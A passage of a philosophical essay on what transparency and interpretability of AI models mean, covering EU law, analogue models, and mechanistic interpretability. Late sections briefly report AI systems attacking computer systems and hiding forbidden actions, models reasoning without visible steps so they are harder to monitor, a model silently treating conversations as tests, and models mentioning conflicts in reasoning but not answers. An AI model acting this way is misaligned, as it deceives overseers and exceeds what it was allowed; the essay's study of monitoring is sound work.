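It is less clear that the stakes change what transparency is. An engineer inspects a bridge more carefully before letting a bus cross than a bicycle, but the bridge is equally strong either way. Similarly, much of what Sullivan asks for concerns how sure researchers must be that they have understood the model. But Sullivan also asks for more detail about how a high-stakes model reaches its outputs, which requires more understanding, not only more certainty. The stakes therefore affect at least how much transparency is enough.

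### The same form in European law

The current text of the EU AI Act, in the European Commission's *Article 13*, requires providers to make high-risk systems "sufficiently transparent to enable deployers to interpret a system's output" and use it appropriately. Deployers are the organisations and professionals that use a system, such as a clinic. The rule also calls for an "appropriate type and degree of transparency", with the aim that providers and deployers meet their other legal duties. It therefore names an audience and a purpose, much as Hayes and colleagues recommend.

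Providers must also supply instructions for use that cover the system's accuracy, known and foreseeable circumstances that could affect it and, when appropriate, the system's performance for particular groups of people. Once an audit had revealed that ink affects the lesion classifier, the instructions would presumably have to mention it. They might also include the answer to the patient's question about skin colour, although under Article 13 they are addressed to the clinic, not the patient.

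*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) postponed this rule along with other duties for high-risk systems. The rule now applies from 2 December 2027 to systems that are high-risk because of listed uses, and from 2 August 2028 to those covered by EU product-safety laws. The law firm Reed Smith's *EU AI Act next level applies as of 2 August 2026* confirms that medical devices still have to comply by the 2028 date, which would include the lesion classifier if a company sold it as a high-risk device. The Commission may limit Article 13 for some products whose own safety laws protect people equally well, and has until 2 August 2027 to specify which.

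One of the European Union's reasons for the delay was that standards explaining how to comply were not ready. Lawmakers had specified the audience and the purpose, but providers still didn't know what would count as "sufficiently transparent".

### Whether a schema rules anything out

The main objection to all these definitions is that they leave the user and the purpose to be filled in but set no threshold, and so exclude nothing. *Users are the North Star for AI Transparency* (Mei, Saxon and colleagues, 2023) reports that earlier EU demands for "meaningful information" and "comprehensible language" left legal scholars and AI practitioners guessing what transparency meant. The paper's own ideal is transparency that is honest, appropriate to the user and informative about the behaviour the user sees. Honesty excludes deception, but the paper defines honest information as "as comprehensive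 as necessary", which again sets no threshold.

A company could also choose the user and the purpose to suit itself. Zednik regards a system as suitably transparent to operators once they know what goes in and what comes out. By that standard, the lesion classifier is transparent to a receptionist who knows where to upload the photograph and where to read the score. The company could then advertise it as "transparent to its users" even though nobody knew about the ink.

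Defenders can reply that a schema does rule out the common claim that a model is transparent "in and of itself". It also blocks an inference people are likely to make, that if developers understand a model, so does everyone who uses it. Páez thinks that many AI researchers build explanations for themselves instead of for the intended users. Having to name the audience and the purpose would make that mistake easier to see, along with the company's trick with the receptionist.

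This reply is correct, but it doesn't achieve much. Humphreys's definition already required an agent, so it too excluded transparency in itself. And requiring people to specify the user and the purpose when they claim a system is transparent doesn't show which of those claims are true.

The purpose can sometimes set the threshold for what counts as "sufficient." If the dermatologist's purpose is to notice when a score is misleading, researchers could show dermatologists photographs with and without ink, together with the classifier's scores, and count how often they overrule the scores that ink has inflated. The required rate would depend on the harm done by needless biopsies and missed melanomas, as Sullivan's argument suggests. Researchers could then test whether a classifier meets the threshold for that purpose.

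This works less well for the tumour biologist, whose purpose is to understand how melanomas grow. Saying that the biologist needs enough information to understand this only repeats the question. The biologist could adopt a more testable purpose, such as predicting which changes to a tumour's cells will slow its growth. But somebody would still have to decide whether predicting this correctly amounts to understanding the tumour, because the schema doesn't specify this.

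## The case for letting modelling practice fix the definition

The schema leaves open what would count as understanding a tumour, but tumour biologists already have ways of deciding this. For example, before they accept that a protein drives a tumour's growth, they usually want evidence that blocking the protein slows the growth. A practice-based definition uses standards like this one to specify what counts as understanding.

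### An economy made of water

In 1949 the economists Bill Phillips and Walter Newlyn built a machine in which water flowed through pipes and clear plastic tanks. The flows stood for income and spending, and the tanks for stocks of money. Frigg and Nguyen (2017), in *The Turn of the Valve*, imagine how the central bank of Guatemala might have used one in 1953, after an American chewing-gum company announced that it would stop buying from the country. The bank's economists close the valve marked "exports". The flow marked "income" falls, the water rises in a tank marked "surplus balances", and a graph marked "interest rates" drops. The bank did buy a machine, but nobody knows exactly how the bank used it.

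The philosopher Max Black had such machines in mind when he described analogue models in 1962. An analogue model reproduces the structure of its target in a different medium. Each relevant element of the model corresponds to exactly one element of the target, and the relations between elements correspond too. One flow in the machine corresponds to exports and another to income. Closing off the first reduces the second, so the model implies that a country that exports less will earn less.

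Not everything the machine needs in order to run stands for something in an economy. Its pump doesn't, and neither does gravity. In 1966 the philosopher Mary Hesse introduced terms for three kinds of analogy between a model and its target. A positive analogy is a respect in which the two are alike, such as the way the flows depend on one another. A negative analogy is a respect in which they are known to differ, such as the pump. A neutral analogy is a respect in which nobody yet knows whether they are alike. Hesse thought that scientists learn from models largely by exploring neutral analogies.

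The machine often leaked onto the floor, and its users first saw this as a technical fault. Later, economists decided the leak could represent money escaping into the black economy. The plumbing was the same, but a negative analogy had become a positive one, or perhaps it had been neutral all along.

Frigg and Nguyen argue that a set of tanks and pipes becomes a model of an economy only when somebody interprets it as one, by pairing physical quantities with economic ones and choosing a scale for each pair. If one litre stands for a trillion pounds and a tank holds three litres, the model represents three trillion pounds. Under another interpretation, the tanks could represent schools and universities, and the water could represent students. The users' interests determine which of the interpreted quantities matter. A plumber's showroom might use the machine to demonstrate the pump, which economists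 ignore.

Users also need what Frigg and Nguyen call a key, which converts the model's results into claims about the target. In their example, the machine's margin of error is 4%, so if it shows an interest rate of 5%, economists can conclude only that the real rate would lie between 4.8% and 5.2%.

An engineer could know everything about the plumbing of a hydraulic model of an economy and not know that it represents an economy. The engineer could learn this by asking the economists who use it, but not by studying the pipes more closely. Humphreys never settled which elements of a process are epistemically relevant. For this machine, the people who use it as a model determine which elements are relevant.

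### Greif's argument

Greif extends this thought to computer models. His argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. A model is transparent to its users to the extent that they grasp the elements that do its representing.
2. A universal computer can model almost anything, so a model's algorithm doesn't show which of its elements represent what.
3. Modellers settle which elements represent what in the course of a particular inquiry.
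4. Therefore, a model's transparency depends chiefly on the purpose of modelling, and not on its computational properties.

The second premise comes from Turing. Around November 1946 he wrote to Ross Ashby, who built machines to imitate the brain, that a digital computer could be "used as a model of any other machine" if it were given suitable instructions, with no change to its design. A program that keeps multiplying a number by 0.9 could model coffee cooling to room temperature, a drug leaving the blood or a car losing its value, and a reader couldn't tell which from the code. Two programs can also model the same thing without sharing a step.

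Even the general character of an algorithm can mislead, because we can't tell from a program's use of random numbers whether its target is random. Monte Carlo methods use random numbers to approximate quantities that are hard to calculate directly. For example, π is not random, but one can estimate it by picking random points in a square. The share that falls inside the largest circle that fits in the square approaches π/4 as more points are picked. Physicists have used the same kind of method to study nuclear explosions, in which the collisions of individual particles do involve chance.

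Greif compares the elements of an analogue model to brushstrokes and those of a computer model to letters. A single brushstroke in a portrait may represent an eyebrow, but the letter "e" represents nothing until it is part of a word.

This leads Greif to separate two sources of opacity, complexity and universality. Explainable AI deals with complexity, but making every step of the lesion classifier easy to follow wouldn't by itself answer the tumour biologist's question about the classifier's target. Most definitions based on the model's inner workings leave this question out. A strength of Greif's first premise is that it makes the question central.

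The premise also explains why some opacity is harmless. An economist can use the Phillips machine well without knowing how the pump works. Greif holds that scientists generally accept opacity in the parts of a model that don't represent anything, and in the abstract of one of his talks he announces "a qualified defence of epistemic opacity" in computer modelling.

Some philosophers would reject the first premise because they doubt that models work by representing anything. *Representation and Artefactualism* describes one such school, the artefactualists, who treat models as tools that people learn from by building and manipulating them. But their view would hardly support defining transparency by computational properties. If a model is a tool, what users have to understand about it presumably depends even more on what they are doing with it.

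A more serious limit is that the premise fits scientific models better than other systems. A developer looking for a memory fault in the lesion classifier needs to know things about it that are unrelated to representation. The premise therefore captures the transparency the tumour biologist wants, but perhaps not every kind that people want.

Greif's second premise may draw the line in the wrong place. Frigg and Nguyen note that any object can in principle serve as a model of anything, so the problem isn't unique to computers. Greif replies that the builders of an analogue model choose its elements for what they will represent, whereas nobody chooses a computer's basic operations that way. That is true of basic operations, but programmers do choose variables for what they will represent. HadCM3's programmers gave the climate model variables for ocean temperature, much as Phillips gave his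 machine a tank for surplus balances. A more important difference may be between models whose builders gave the parts something to represent and trained networks, in which nobody assigned a meaning to the weights.

If even a tank of water represents money only because somebody interprets it that way, this does not weaken the practice-based view, because the third premise then holds for material models as well as for programs.

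Greif allows an exception for targets that compute. Turing modelled his machines on clerks who calculated with pencil and paper, so the steps of a simple program can correspond to the steps a clerk would take. In such a case, the algorithm shows how the target works. But someone must first establish, by means other than the algorithm, that the target computes in that way.

The premises don't give enough support for the word "chiefly" in the conclusion. The clinic's five-question sheet and the lesion classifier can both be used to decide whose mole needs a biopsy, but the sheet is far easier to understand because the classifier has millions of weights. Greif accepts that users will often need to be able to follow the algorithm, and adds that this isn't enough. His premises support the claim that the purpose determines which elements users have to grasp, but whether users can grasp them still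 depends partly on the computation.

### Two kinds of network

Greif supports the conclusion by comparing deep neural networks with models of predictive processing. Predictive processing is the theory that the brain constantly predicts its sensory input and corrects the predictions that turn out wrong. In a typical model, each layer predicts the activity of the layer below, which sends back only the difference between the predicted and actual activity.

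Suppose a layer predicts a brightness of 10 and the input is 14, so the error is 4. If the layer corrects half of each error, its next prediction is 12, and the next error is 2 as long as the light doesn't change. In symbols, the prediction μ becomes μ + *k*(*x* − μ), where *x* is the input and *k* is the share of the error that the layer corrects. Engineers compress images in a similar way, by storing only the difference between each pixel and the value predicted from its neighbours.

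The scientists who build these models intend the parts to correspond to something in the brain. Signals going down through the layers stand for the brain's predictions, and signals going up stand for the errors in those predictions. Someone who knows this can work out what to look for in an experiment, such as a stronger response to a surprising sound than to an expected one.

Deep networks such as the lesion classifier belong to the same broad family. They too consist of layers of simple connected units, and the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton contributed to both lines of research. But their developers mostly want them to perform a task well, so they freely depart from how brains work and don't usually design any unit to stand for a feature of the world. According to Greif, models of predictive processing offer their users something to grasp that deep networks largely lack, even though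 the two are closely related as computations. He attributes the difference to the modellers' aims.

Greif judges models by a criterion from the philosopher Henk de Regt, who calls a theory intelligible to scientists if they can recognise its characteristic consequences without doing exact calculations. Someone who understands the labels on the Phillips machine can see that closing the export valve will lower income, even if they can't say by how much. The cosine formula for the pendulum also meets the criterion.

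Greif argues that people who build computer models have three options. They can give up on intelligibility and settle for useful results. They can build a second model to make the first one's algorithm easier to follow, as researchers in explainable AI do. Or they can design the model to meet de Regt's criterion by itself. He places deep networks under the first option and models of predictive processing under the third. Other philosophers view deep networks more favourably, and *Do Machine Learning Models Represent their Targets?* (2022) argues that these networks can represent their targets much as highly idealised models do.

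### Transparent but possibly false

Greif's favoured example, predictive processing, has a weakness. He concedes that nobody had independently verified its models when he wrote. If the brain doesn't work by correcting predictions, the signals in these models that supposedly represent its errors correspond to nothing in the brain. It may seem odd to call a model transparent if what it shows doesn't exist.

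The best reply is to separate understanding a model from believing it. In Nautilus' *The Rube Goldberg Machine That Mastered Keynesian Economics*, the engineer Allan McRobie explains that the Phillips machine uses water to solve the equations of Keynesian economics, but says he can't judge how well those equations describe real economies because he isn't an economist. Frigg and Nguyen similarly hold that a model that misrepresents its target still represents it. By that standard, a model of predictive processing could be fully transparent and false.

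This reply seems correct, but it makes transparency look too easy to achieve. Suppose the tumour biologist simply declares that the strongest signal in the lesion classifier's last layer represents how fast the tumour is growing. Everyone can understand that interpretation, so if an interpretation is enough, the biologist has made the classifier more transparent just by declaring it.

Frigg and Nguyen's account offers part of an answer. People are free to choose an interpretation, but they can't then choose what the model implies. The biologist's declaration implies that some tumours are growing twice as fast as others, and anyone with repeated scans of the same patients could check this. Black also thought that analogue models yield only plausible hypotheses, which scientists must confirm by other means. A practice-based definition could therefore require that users be able to test the interpretation,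 without requiring that it has already passed. Predictive processing models meet this condition if their builders specify precisely enough which brain signals carry predictions and which carry errors.

The tumour biologist would still want more than transparency, because a transparent but false model of tumour growth would be useful mainly for how easily its mistakes could be found. Greif's example can therefore illustrate what transparency is without showing that such models have taught anyone how the brain works.

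### One network with two purposes

Greif's comparison isn't controlled, because the two kinds of network differ in more than their purposes. The lesion classifier, for example, has no layers that predict the activity of the layers below. A better test would keep the network the same and change only what people use it for.

Neuroscientists have come close to doing this. *Why Are Human Epistemic Agents Not Displaced in Machine Learning Scientific Inquiries?* (Styger, de Heer Kloots and colleagues, 2026) describes experiments in which researchers record people's brain activity while they look at pictures or read. The researchers then give the same pictures or text to a neural network and use its internal activity to predict the brain activity. In an earlier study of people reading a story, researchers predicted brain activity from features they chose themselves, such as each word's length and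 grammatical category. Predictions based on the internal activity of language models later proved more accurate.

Engineers trained many of these networks to label photographs or predict the next word, not to explain the brain. Neuroscientists can take such a network, leave its weights unchanged, and treat its layers as possible counterparts of stages of processing in the brain. Kieval (2026), in *Deep Neural Networks, Architectural Constraints, and Scientific Representation*, also treats this use as a special case, with methods quite unlike those of scientists who use networks only for prediction. So the purpose changes which elements matter and what they might represent, as Greif's third premise implies.

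But the new purpose did not make the networks easy to understand. Styger and colleagues report that critics object that nobody can interpret the internal states that make the predictions so accurate, so the predictions don't explain how the brain works. Two of these critics, Guest and Martin, point out that one could predict the position of a clock's hands perfectly from a digital display without learning how either clock works. Other neuroscientists accept networks they can't interpret. They argue that the brain may respond to features that people have no words for, so researchers shouldn't insist on predictors they can name.

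When the purpose changed but the weights stayed the same, most of the opacity remained, which is evidence against the claim that transparency depends chiefly on purpose. The neuroscientists also disagree about how much they need to understand, so anyone who wants practice to fix the definition would have to decide whose practice counts and whether a whole community could be wrong about this.

Styger and colleagues study such cases from what they call a practice perspective. The philosopher Hasok Chang recommends looking at what scientists do as well as at the theories they produce, and Styger and colleagues borrow his questions about who carries out the activity and for what purpose, what tools they need, what choices they can make, and who judges the results by which criteria.

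Asking these questions reveals facts that inspecting the finished model would miss. Language researchers used to choose the features their programs relied on. Now networks learn the features, and a new field is trying to find out what they have learned. Many researchers can reach the largest models only through a company's interface, so they can study the outputs but not the weights. In the experiments on the brain, scientists still choose the stimuli, the network, its training data and the layer used for prediction. By varying these choices, they can learn which ones improve the predictions, even when they can't interpret any of the network's individual units.

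Despite this attention to practice, Styger and colleagues don't offer a practice-based definition. They explicitly leave the analysis of transparency and explainability to others, and ask how much of each is desirable or required in a given context. Asking that requires at least a rough idea of what transparency is.

### How modellers change the degree of opacity

San Pedro gives practice a different role. Humphreys left readers to define partial opacity, and San Pedro argues that opacity in general comes in degrees. Even a process that is essentially opaque to humans can become less opaque, but only down to a limit.

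Modellers can also change the process itself, as when they replace sin φ with φ in the pendulum equation. Scientists routinely make such changes, for example by dropping variables or replacing a complicated calculation with an empirical rule. San Pedro concludes that opacity depends on people's abilities, what they know and also how they interact with the process, which is a matter of scientific practice.

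San Pedro suggests that making a model less opaque may also make us less certain that it is right. The cosine formula, which simplifies the pendulum's motion, implies that a pendulum takes the same time to swing however far it is pulled back. But a pendulum released at 20 degrees takes about 0.8% longer than the formula predicts, and one released at 90 degrees takes about 18% longer. The formula may be good enough for a physics lesson, but a clock designed with it would lose about eleven minutes a day if its pendulum swung out to 20 degrees. Nor can someone use the formula to learn why wide swings take longer, because the simplification removes that effect. How much simplification is acceptable therefore depends on what the model is for.

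San Pedro also considers whether the opacity disappears. A student who replaces sin φ with φ because a textbook recommends it may have no idea why this works or when it fails. In that case, expert knowledge has only moved the opacity from the computation to the approximation. This seems less worrying than the opacity of the computation, since the student can learn the reason in an afternoon, but nobody can learn to do billions of calculations by hand.

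These points show that practice can change how opaque a model is, but not that it determines what "opaque" means. Similarly, exercise changes people's blood pressure without changing what "blood pressure" means. San Pedro in fact starts from Humphreys's definition and adds to it.

### From "not computation alone" to "only practice"

These arguments make a good case that computational properties alone can't define transparency, but they don't show that only practice can. Chemical analysis can't show that a banknote is money, because that depends on whether people accept it as payment. But "money is whatever people generally accept as payment" is still a general definition. We can know what "money" means without studying a particular country, although we have to study the country to find out what its money is.

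Greif's first premise works in the same way. It defines transparency for any scientific model and any user, and one can arrive at it by thinking about what models are for. De Regt's criterion is equally general. Practice then determines which elements of a particular model are representational. So far this is a schema, but its fixed part already excludes the receptionist who knows only where to read the score and the developer who can recompute every score but doesn't know what any of the network's signals stand for.

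The conclusion that only practice can define transparency requires a further premise with two parts. The first is that representing something, and grasping what represents it, consist only in meeting a research community's standards. Otherwise, philosophers could define transparency by a relation between model, user and target that holds whatever the community thinks. The second is that the standards of different communities have no informative core in common, since philosophers could otherwise use that core to define transparency.

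Some philosophers accept something like the first part, at least for representation. Kieval describes deflationary views, held by Mauricio Suárez and by Khalifa, Millson and Risjord, which reduce representation to the social practices by which scientists justify inferences from a model to its target. He contrasts these with what he calls pragmatic representationalism, a family of views on which users help to determine what a model represents, but an objective relation such as similarity explains why they can learn from it. The economists can decide which tank stands for surplus balances, but not whether Guatemala's economy behaves like the water.

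Pragmatic representationalism is enough to support Greif's third premise, but not the stronger conclusion. If learning from a model depends on a real similarity, part of what the biologist needs to know about the lesion classifier doesn't depend on what tumour biologists count as understanding.

Even a deflationary view doesn't supply the second part. Khalifa and colleagues hold that a model represents a target if and only if it has scientifically justified consequences that answer questions about the target. For a consequence to be justified, a community must do five things: derive a conclusion from the model, interpret the model's parts using what it knows about the target, show that this interpretation can answer the question, justify its measurements, and make sure that no known fact defeats the conclusion. Economists and neuroscientists will do these things differently, but the list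 is the same for both. One could try to write a similar list for transparency.

None of these philosophers clearly defends the full claim that only practice can define transparency. Greif comes closest, because he makes the purpose of modelling the main factor and denies that an algorithm can reveal what a model represents. But he writes only that "in many cases" there is no universal standard for what counts as epistemically relevant. San Pedro makes the weaker claim that practice matters alongside the agent's nature and knowledge. Styger and colleagues make a claim about how to study machine learning and who is responsible for it. Suárez makes the strongest claims about practice, as do Khalifa and colleagues, but their subject is representation.

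A defender of the full claim could still argue that the general definitions get their content from practice, with "grasp" as the most obvious example. An economist grasps the Phillips machine by watching the water and predicting where it will go next. Some neuroscientists are satisfied once they know which changes to a network improve its predictions of the brain, while others want to be able to say what each part responds to. If these achievements have nothing important in common, then "users grasp the elements that do the representing" describes several different conditions.

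However, these cases may have something in common, since in each one people can say how the results would change if some part of the model were different. De Regt's criterion and Hills's account of understanding both involve roughly this kind of ability. Finding out whether it is present whenever researchers call a model transparent, and whether it is enough for them, requires studying how they use the word and what they test.

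## How AI researchers use the terms

In *Adoption of Explainable Natural Language Processing*, Dhaini, Müller and colleagues (2025) asked 15 specialists to define "explainability" and "interpretability". Ten of the specialists worked in industry and five at universities, all on explaining software that processes text, such as hate-speech detectors. Seven treated the two words as interchangeable. Ten took interpretability to mean understanding the model itself, including its inner workings, regardless of any particular output, and ten took explainability to mean explaining a model's outputs and decisions, whatever happens inside it.

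Seven and ten add up to more than 15, so at least two of the 15 people called the words interchangeable and also gave interpretability a meaning of its own. These answers can be consistent. A physicist, for example, may use "speed" and "velocity" interchangeably in conversation but distinguish them in a calculation.

Other authors distinguish the terms differently. The textbook chapter *Interpretability* uses the word partly to mean understanding the cause of a decision, which these ten people would probably call explainability, and Barbiero and colleagues use it mainly to mean predicting what a model will do. One interviewee's example of interpretability was understanding how training updates a model's weights, which concerns the learning algorithm rather than the trained model.

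The interviewees agreed more about what they wanted from an explanation than about what to call it. They wanted it to reflect what the model really does, be easy to understand and help them find faults. All 15 used LIME or a similar method. These methods explain individual outputs, so they provide what most interviewees called explainability, but little of what they called interpretability. Eleven of the 15 said their methods weren't good enough for their goals.

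The study is small, and Dhaini and colleagues warn against generalising from its percentages. Most of the 94 people they approached didn't take part. They found that researchers' terminology varied more than practitioners', but with so few researchers this could easily be chance.

Asking people for definitions is also an unreliable way to find out whether they share a concept. Most people would struggle to define "lie", yet they mostly agree on which statements are lies. A better test would be to describe the same twenty systems to every interviewee and ask who understands each system well enough, and why. If the answers mostly matched, the differing definitions might just be poor descriptions of one concept. Without such a test, the interviews show that researchers define the terms differently, but not whether they have different concepts in mind.

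### Four meanings of "mechanistic"

Many researchers who study the insides of neural networks call their work mechanistic interpretability. Saphra and Wiegreffe (2024), in *Mechanistic?*, distinguish four senses of the term:

- In the narrow technical sense, it is research that finds causal mechanisms inside a network that help to turn its inputs into its outputs.
- In the broad technical sense, it is any research that describes a model's internals, such as its weights or activity.
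- In the narrow cultural sense, it is any research by members of a particular community, which grew up around the term.
- In the broad cultural sense, it is any research on the interpretability of AI, especially of language models.

Saphra and Wiegreffe illustrate the narrow technical sense with a language model that reads "ABABA" and predicts "B". The model has components called attention heads, which draw information from earlier parts of the text. Some heads find an earlier "A", and others pick out whatever followed it. This explains part of how the model gets from input to output, but not how it detects that the text is a repeating pattern. Some researchers want to reserve "mechanistic" for explanations of the whole process, which would exclude most of the early work.

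The senses give different verdicts on three studies that someone might do on the lesion classifier:

| Study | Narrow technical | Broad technical | Broad cultural |
|---|---|---|---|
| Switch off an internal signal that responds to ink, and see whether the score falls | yes | yes | yes |
| Show that a signal is strongest on photographs with ink | no | yes | yes |
| Digitally remove the ink, and see whether the score falls | no | no | yes |

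In the narrow cultural sense, whether any of the three counts as mechanistic depends on who did the study. The dermatologist might learn most from removing the ink, even though it is the least mechanistic of the three. So calling research mechanistic doesn't establish how much it helps a particular person understand a model.

Chris Olah, then a researcher at OpenAI, coined the term "mechanistic interpretability" for a series of articles that began in 2020. He wanted to distinguish the study of a network's internal circuits from heatmaps, which dominated research on image classifiers but were increasingly distrusted by researchers. In a 2021 article, Olah and colleagues, by then at the AI company Anthropic, compared the work to a programmer trying to turn a compiled program back into readable source code.

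That article was about language models. Other researchers had been studying the insides of these models since at least 2016 and had held their own workshop since 2018. The newcomers often came from outside the field because they worried that AI might threaten humanity's existence. Until mid-2023, they published mostly on blogs and forums. Established researchers complained on social media that the newcomers were reinventing old methods.

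By then the two groups were hard to distinguish on technical grounds. In a popular 2022 guide, Neel Nanda, a leading researcher in the newer community, wrote that mechanistic interpretability "feels distinct" because of its culture and research taste. He counted one technique as mechanistic but not a well-known study that had used it. Many in the older community have since adopted the "mechanistic" label too. Saphra and Wiegreffe suggest this is partly because students and funders are keen on it.

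Saphra and Wiegreffe are researchers in the field, and they draw their evidence from papers, guides and social-media posts. They make a good case that all four senses exist, but they can't show which is the most common because they don't count how often people use each one.

The history of these terms shows why usage can be an unreliable basis for a definition. A word can spread because of who uses it, in which case its use shows who belongs to a community rather than what that community requires for understanding. Comparing only vocabularies can also suggest two concepts where there may be one. For several years, the two communities had different names for their work, although both looked for concepts in individual neurons and trained small models to read information from a network's internal activity.

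### A definition by aims

Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, set aside the idea that a science is whatever its scientists do, and define mechanistic interpretability by its goal. It seeks explanations of neural networks that meet four conditions:

- *Model-level.* The explanation concerns the network alone, and not the prompts, tools and other software around it. Reading the steps that a chatbot writes out before it answers doesn't count, because those belong to the whole system.
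- *Ontic.* The explanation refers to things that are really there in the network. A simplified rule that is merely "true enough", which Páez would accept, doesn't qualify.
- *Causal-mechanistic.* The explanation follows the causes step by step from input to output, without gaps. A correlation isn't enough, and neither is a general law or a statement of what something is for, such as that the heart is for pumping blood.
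- *Falsifiable.* Some possible observation would show the explanation to be wrong. "This signal detects ink" is falsifiable, because one can check the signal on photographs with and without ink.

They also distinguish two ways an explanation can fit a model. It is behaviourally faithful if it leads to the same outputs as the model, and explanatorily faithful to the extent that its intermediate steps match the network's activity at each layer. This separates the two networks that Barbiero and colleagues' conditions don't distinguish. The explanation "It counts the signs" is behaviourally faithful to both networks, but explanatorily faithful only to the one that counts, not the one that uses a table.

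It is less clear whether the definition fits what researchers do. Ayonrinde and Jaburi hold that causal-mechanistic explanations are necessary to the field's practice. Saphra and Wiegreffe observe that current research under this name rarely mentions causality. Both could be right if researchers look for causes without using the word. But the unsupported causal claims that Joshi and colleagues reported suggest that many researchers try to meet the standard but fail.

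Researchers' explicit definitions tend to be narrower than their everyday use of the terms. *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (2024), a review of the field, describes mechanistic interpretability as uncovering "precise causal mechanisms from inputs to outputs". Much of the work that researchers call mechanistic wouldn't fit that description. Anyone basing a definition on researchers' practice would have to choose between what they say the term means and what they apply it to.

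Ayonrinde and Jaburi intend their definition as a whole to be about aims, but its model-level condition comes from practice. They acknowledge that one could also look for causal mechanisms in whole systems, and that the field settled on models for historical reasons.

The four conditions also seem to admit too much. A complete record of the four billion multiplications behind one of the lesion classifier's scores concerns only the network, refers to real quantities, leaves no gaps and could turn out to contain an error, but nobody would learn anything from reading it. Ayonrinde and Jaburi could reply that such a record isn't an explanation, because they hold that explanations compress what they explain in a way that helps people understand it. This excludes the record only by relying on "understand", the word that caused trouble for Beisbart.

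They accept that the best explanation of a network depends on which concepts a person starts with and what the person wants to do. Someone who wants to steer a model roughly needs less precision than someone who has to guarantee its safety. So this definition, too, is incomplete until the user and the purpose are specified. It also depends on a conjecture they call the Principle of Explanatory Optimism, which holds that humans can understand the algorithms that networks learn when they generalise to new data. If the conjecture is false, the definition will still describe what researchers are looking for, but they will often fail to find it.

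### From complete explanations to useful tools

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, once described the goal of interpretability as something like an extremely accurate MRI scan that would "fully reveal the inner workings of an AI model". For years, the main aim of the company's interpretability team was to break networks down into understandable components and describe how these work together. In December 2026, Lindsey (2026) explained in *Interpretability team priorities update* that the team now concentrates more on research that could help with AI safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months.

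Lindsey gives several reasons. First, people often check on an AI model by reading its written reasoning, which is becoming less informative. Anthropic found that Claude Mythos 5.2 was much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing down the steps, and OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra had similarly become harder to monitor. Second, AI systems have attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions, so Anthropic needs to investigate what led to this behaviour. Third, a complete account of a model's mechanisms has proved difficult to achieve.

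A team at Google DeepMind had made a similar change a year earlier. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, Nanda, Engels and colleagues (2025) announced that they had moved from ambitious reverse-engineering to working directly on problems that matter for making advanced AI go well. In a talk about the change, *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, the team's leader recommended testing methods on tasks that stand in for important safety problems and that researchers can try on today's models.

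Some tools meet the new criterion but would fail the older one. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool built at Anthropic from two copies of a language model. One copy turns a piece of the original model's internal activity into a written description. The other is trained to reconstruct the activity from the description alone. Training rewards accurate reconstructions, and therefore descriptions that preserve information, but it doesn't directly reward descriptions for being readable or true.

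The descriptions turned out to be readable anyway. When Anthropic checked its Claude Opus 4.6 model before release, the descriptions indicated that the model had sometimes treated a conversation as a test without saying so. The researchers then confirmed such findings by other methods. In another test, AI agents had to work out what was wrong with a deliberately misaligned model, and those with the tool did better than those without it.

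A reader can learn from such a description what information is present at one point in a network, but not the steps by which the network produced or used it. The description therefore isn't a causal-mechanistic explanation in Ayonrinde and Jaburi's sense. The tool passes a different test, which is whether people who use it find more problems.

Researchers who have shifted away from seeking a full understanding of models and those who still pursue it seem to agree about what full understanding would be, and to disagree about whether pursuing it is the best use of their time. A shift in priorities needn't change what a term means, just as a hospital that spends less on curing a disease and more on relieving its symptoms hasn't changed the meaning of "cure". Lindsey still treats a complete account as something the team lacks, and warns that the tools for putting internal activity into words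 aren't yet reliable enough to be a main line of defence. *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*, which defends the older programme, sets the goal of fully understanding how networks work and argues that this makes it much easier to find out what is really going on.

This is slight evidence of a shared concept, at least among people who work on the same kind of model. If researchers began to say that they fully understood a model merely because their monitors detected its misbehaviour, that would be better evidence of a change in meaning.

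### Transparency as something a model does

Some researchers now apply the term "epistemic transparency" to what a model tells its users. Luo, Rath and colleagues (2026), in *Choosing a Side Is Not Enough*, studied what language models do when a user gives them a document that contradicts what they learned in training. They call a model epistemically transparent if it makes the conflict clear and lets the user check the claim.

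Luo and colleagues began with 150 exam questions in health, psychology and economics, and kept 86 that allowed a plausible conflict and that all the models usually answered correctly. For each question, another AI model wrote a social-media post, an encyclopaedia-style article and a formal paper supporting a wrong answer. The researchers then asked each model to use the documents in a task with low or high stakes.

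In one question, a man has a stab wound and inaudible heart sounds. The right treatment is to drain fluid from around his heart, but the documents recommend draining the chest cavity. The user wants to expand personal study notes in the low-stakes task and to update an emergency department's protocol in the high-stakes one.

Luo and colleagues scored six kinds of behaviour:

| Behaviour | When it applies | What would count in this example |
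|---|---|---|
| Compliance | always | writing the notes or the protocol |
| Conflict detection | always | pointing out that the recommended treatment contradicts what the model learned |
| Proposing an alternative | if the model refuses | offering to draft a corrected protocol |
| Correction | if it complies | stating that doctors should drain the fluid around the heart |
| Explicit attribution | if it complies | marking which claims come from the document |
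| Preserving the reader's agency | if it complies | naming a guideline against which to check the treatment |

Luo and colleagues tested GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 5, Gemini 3.5 Flash, Qwen3.6-27B and DeepSeek V4 Pro. In a multiple-choice version of the test, which also used questions from two older collections, every prompt contained a conflict, but only about a third of the responses pointed it out. In the more realistic tasks, GPT-5.4 usually did what the user asked and corrected the claim more often than the other models. Claude Sonnet 5 refused more often. The researchers thought models should become more cautious as the stakes, the document's credibility and the subject's risks increase, but none of the five did so consistently.

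The models were least transparent about the most plausible claims, where users most needed transparency. They pointed out only about a quarter of these claims, compared with nearly all of the most implausible ones. In the multiple-choice test, Gemini, Qwen and DeepSeek mentioned the conflict more often in their written reasoning than in their answers, so a user who saw only the answer could miss it.

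These results have limitations, since another language model did the scoring and the tested models occasionally reported a conflict when the document was accurate. OpenAI and Anthropic have also released stronger models than the ones in the study.

A model can be transparent in this way without anyone understanding how it works. If the lesion classifier printed "there is ink in this photograph, so the score may be too high", it would be transparent in roughly Luo and colleagues' sense, even if nobody could say how it detected the ink. The clinic's five-question scoring sheet lacks this sort of transparency because it gives no such warnings, although anyone can understand it.

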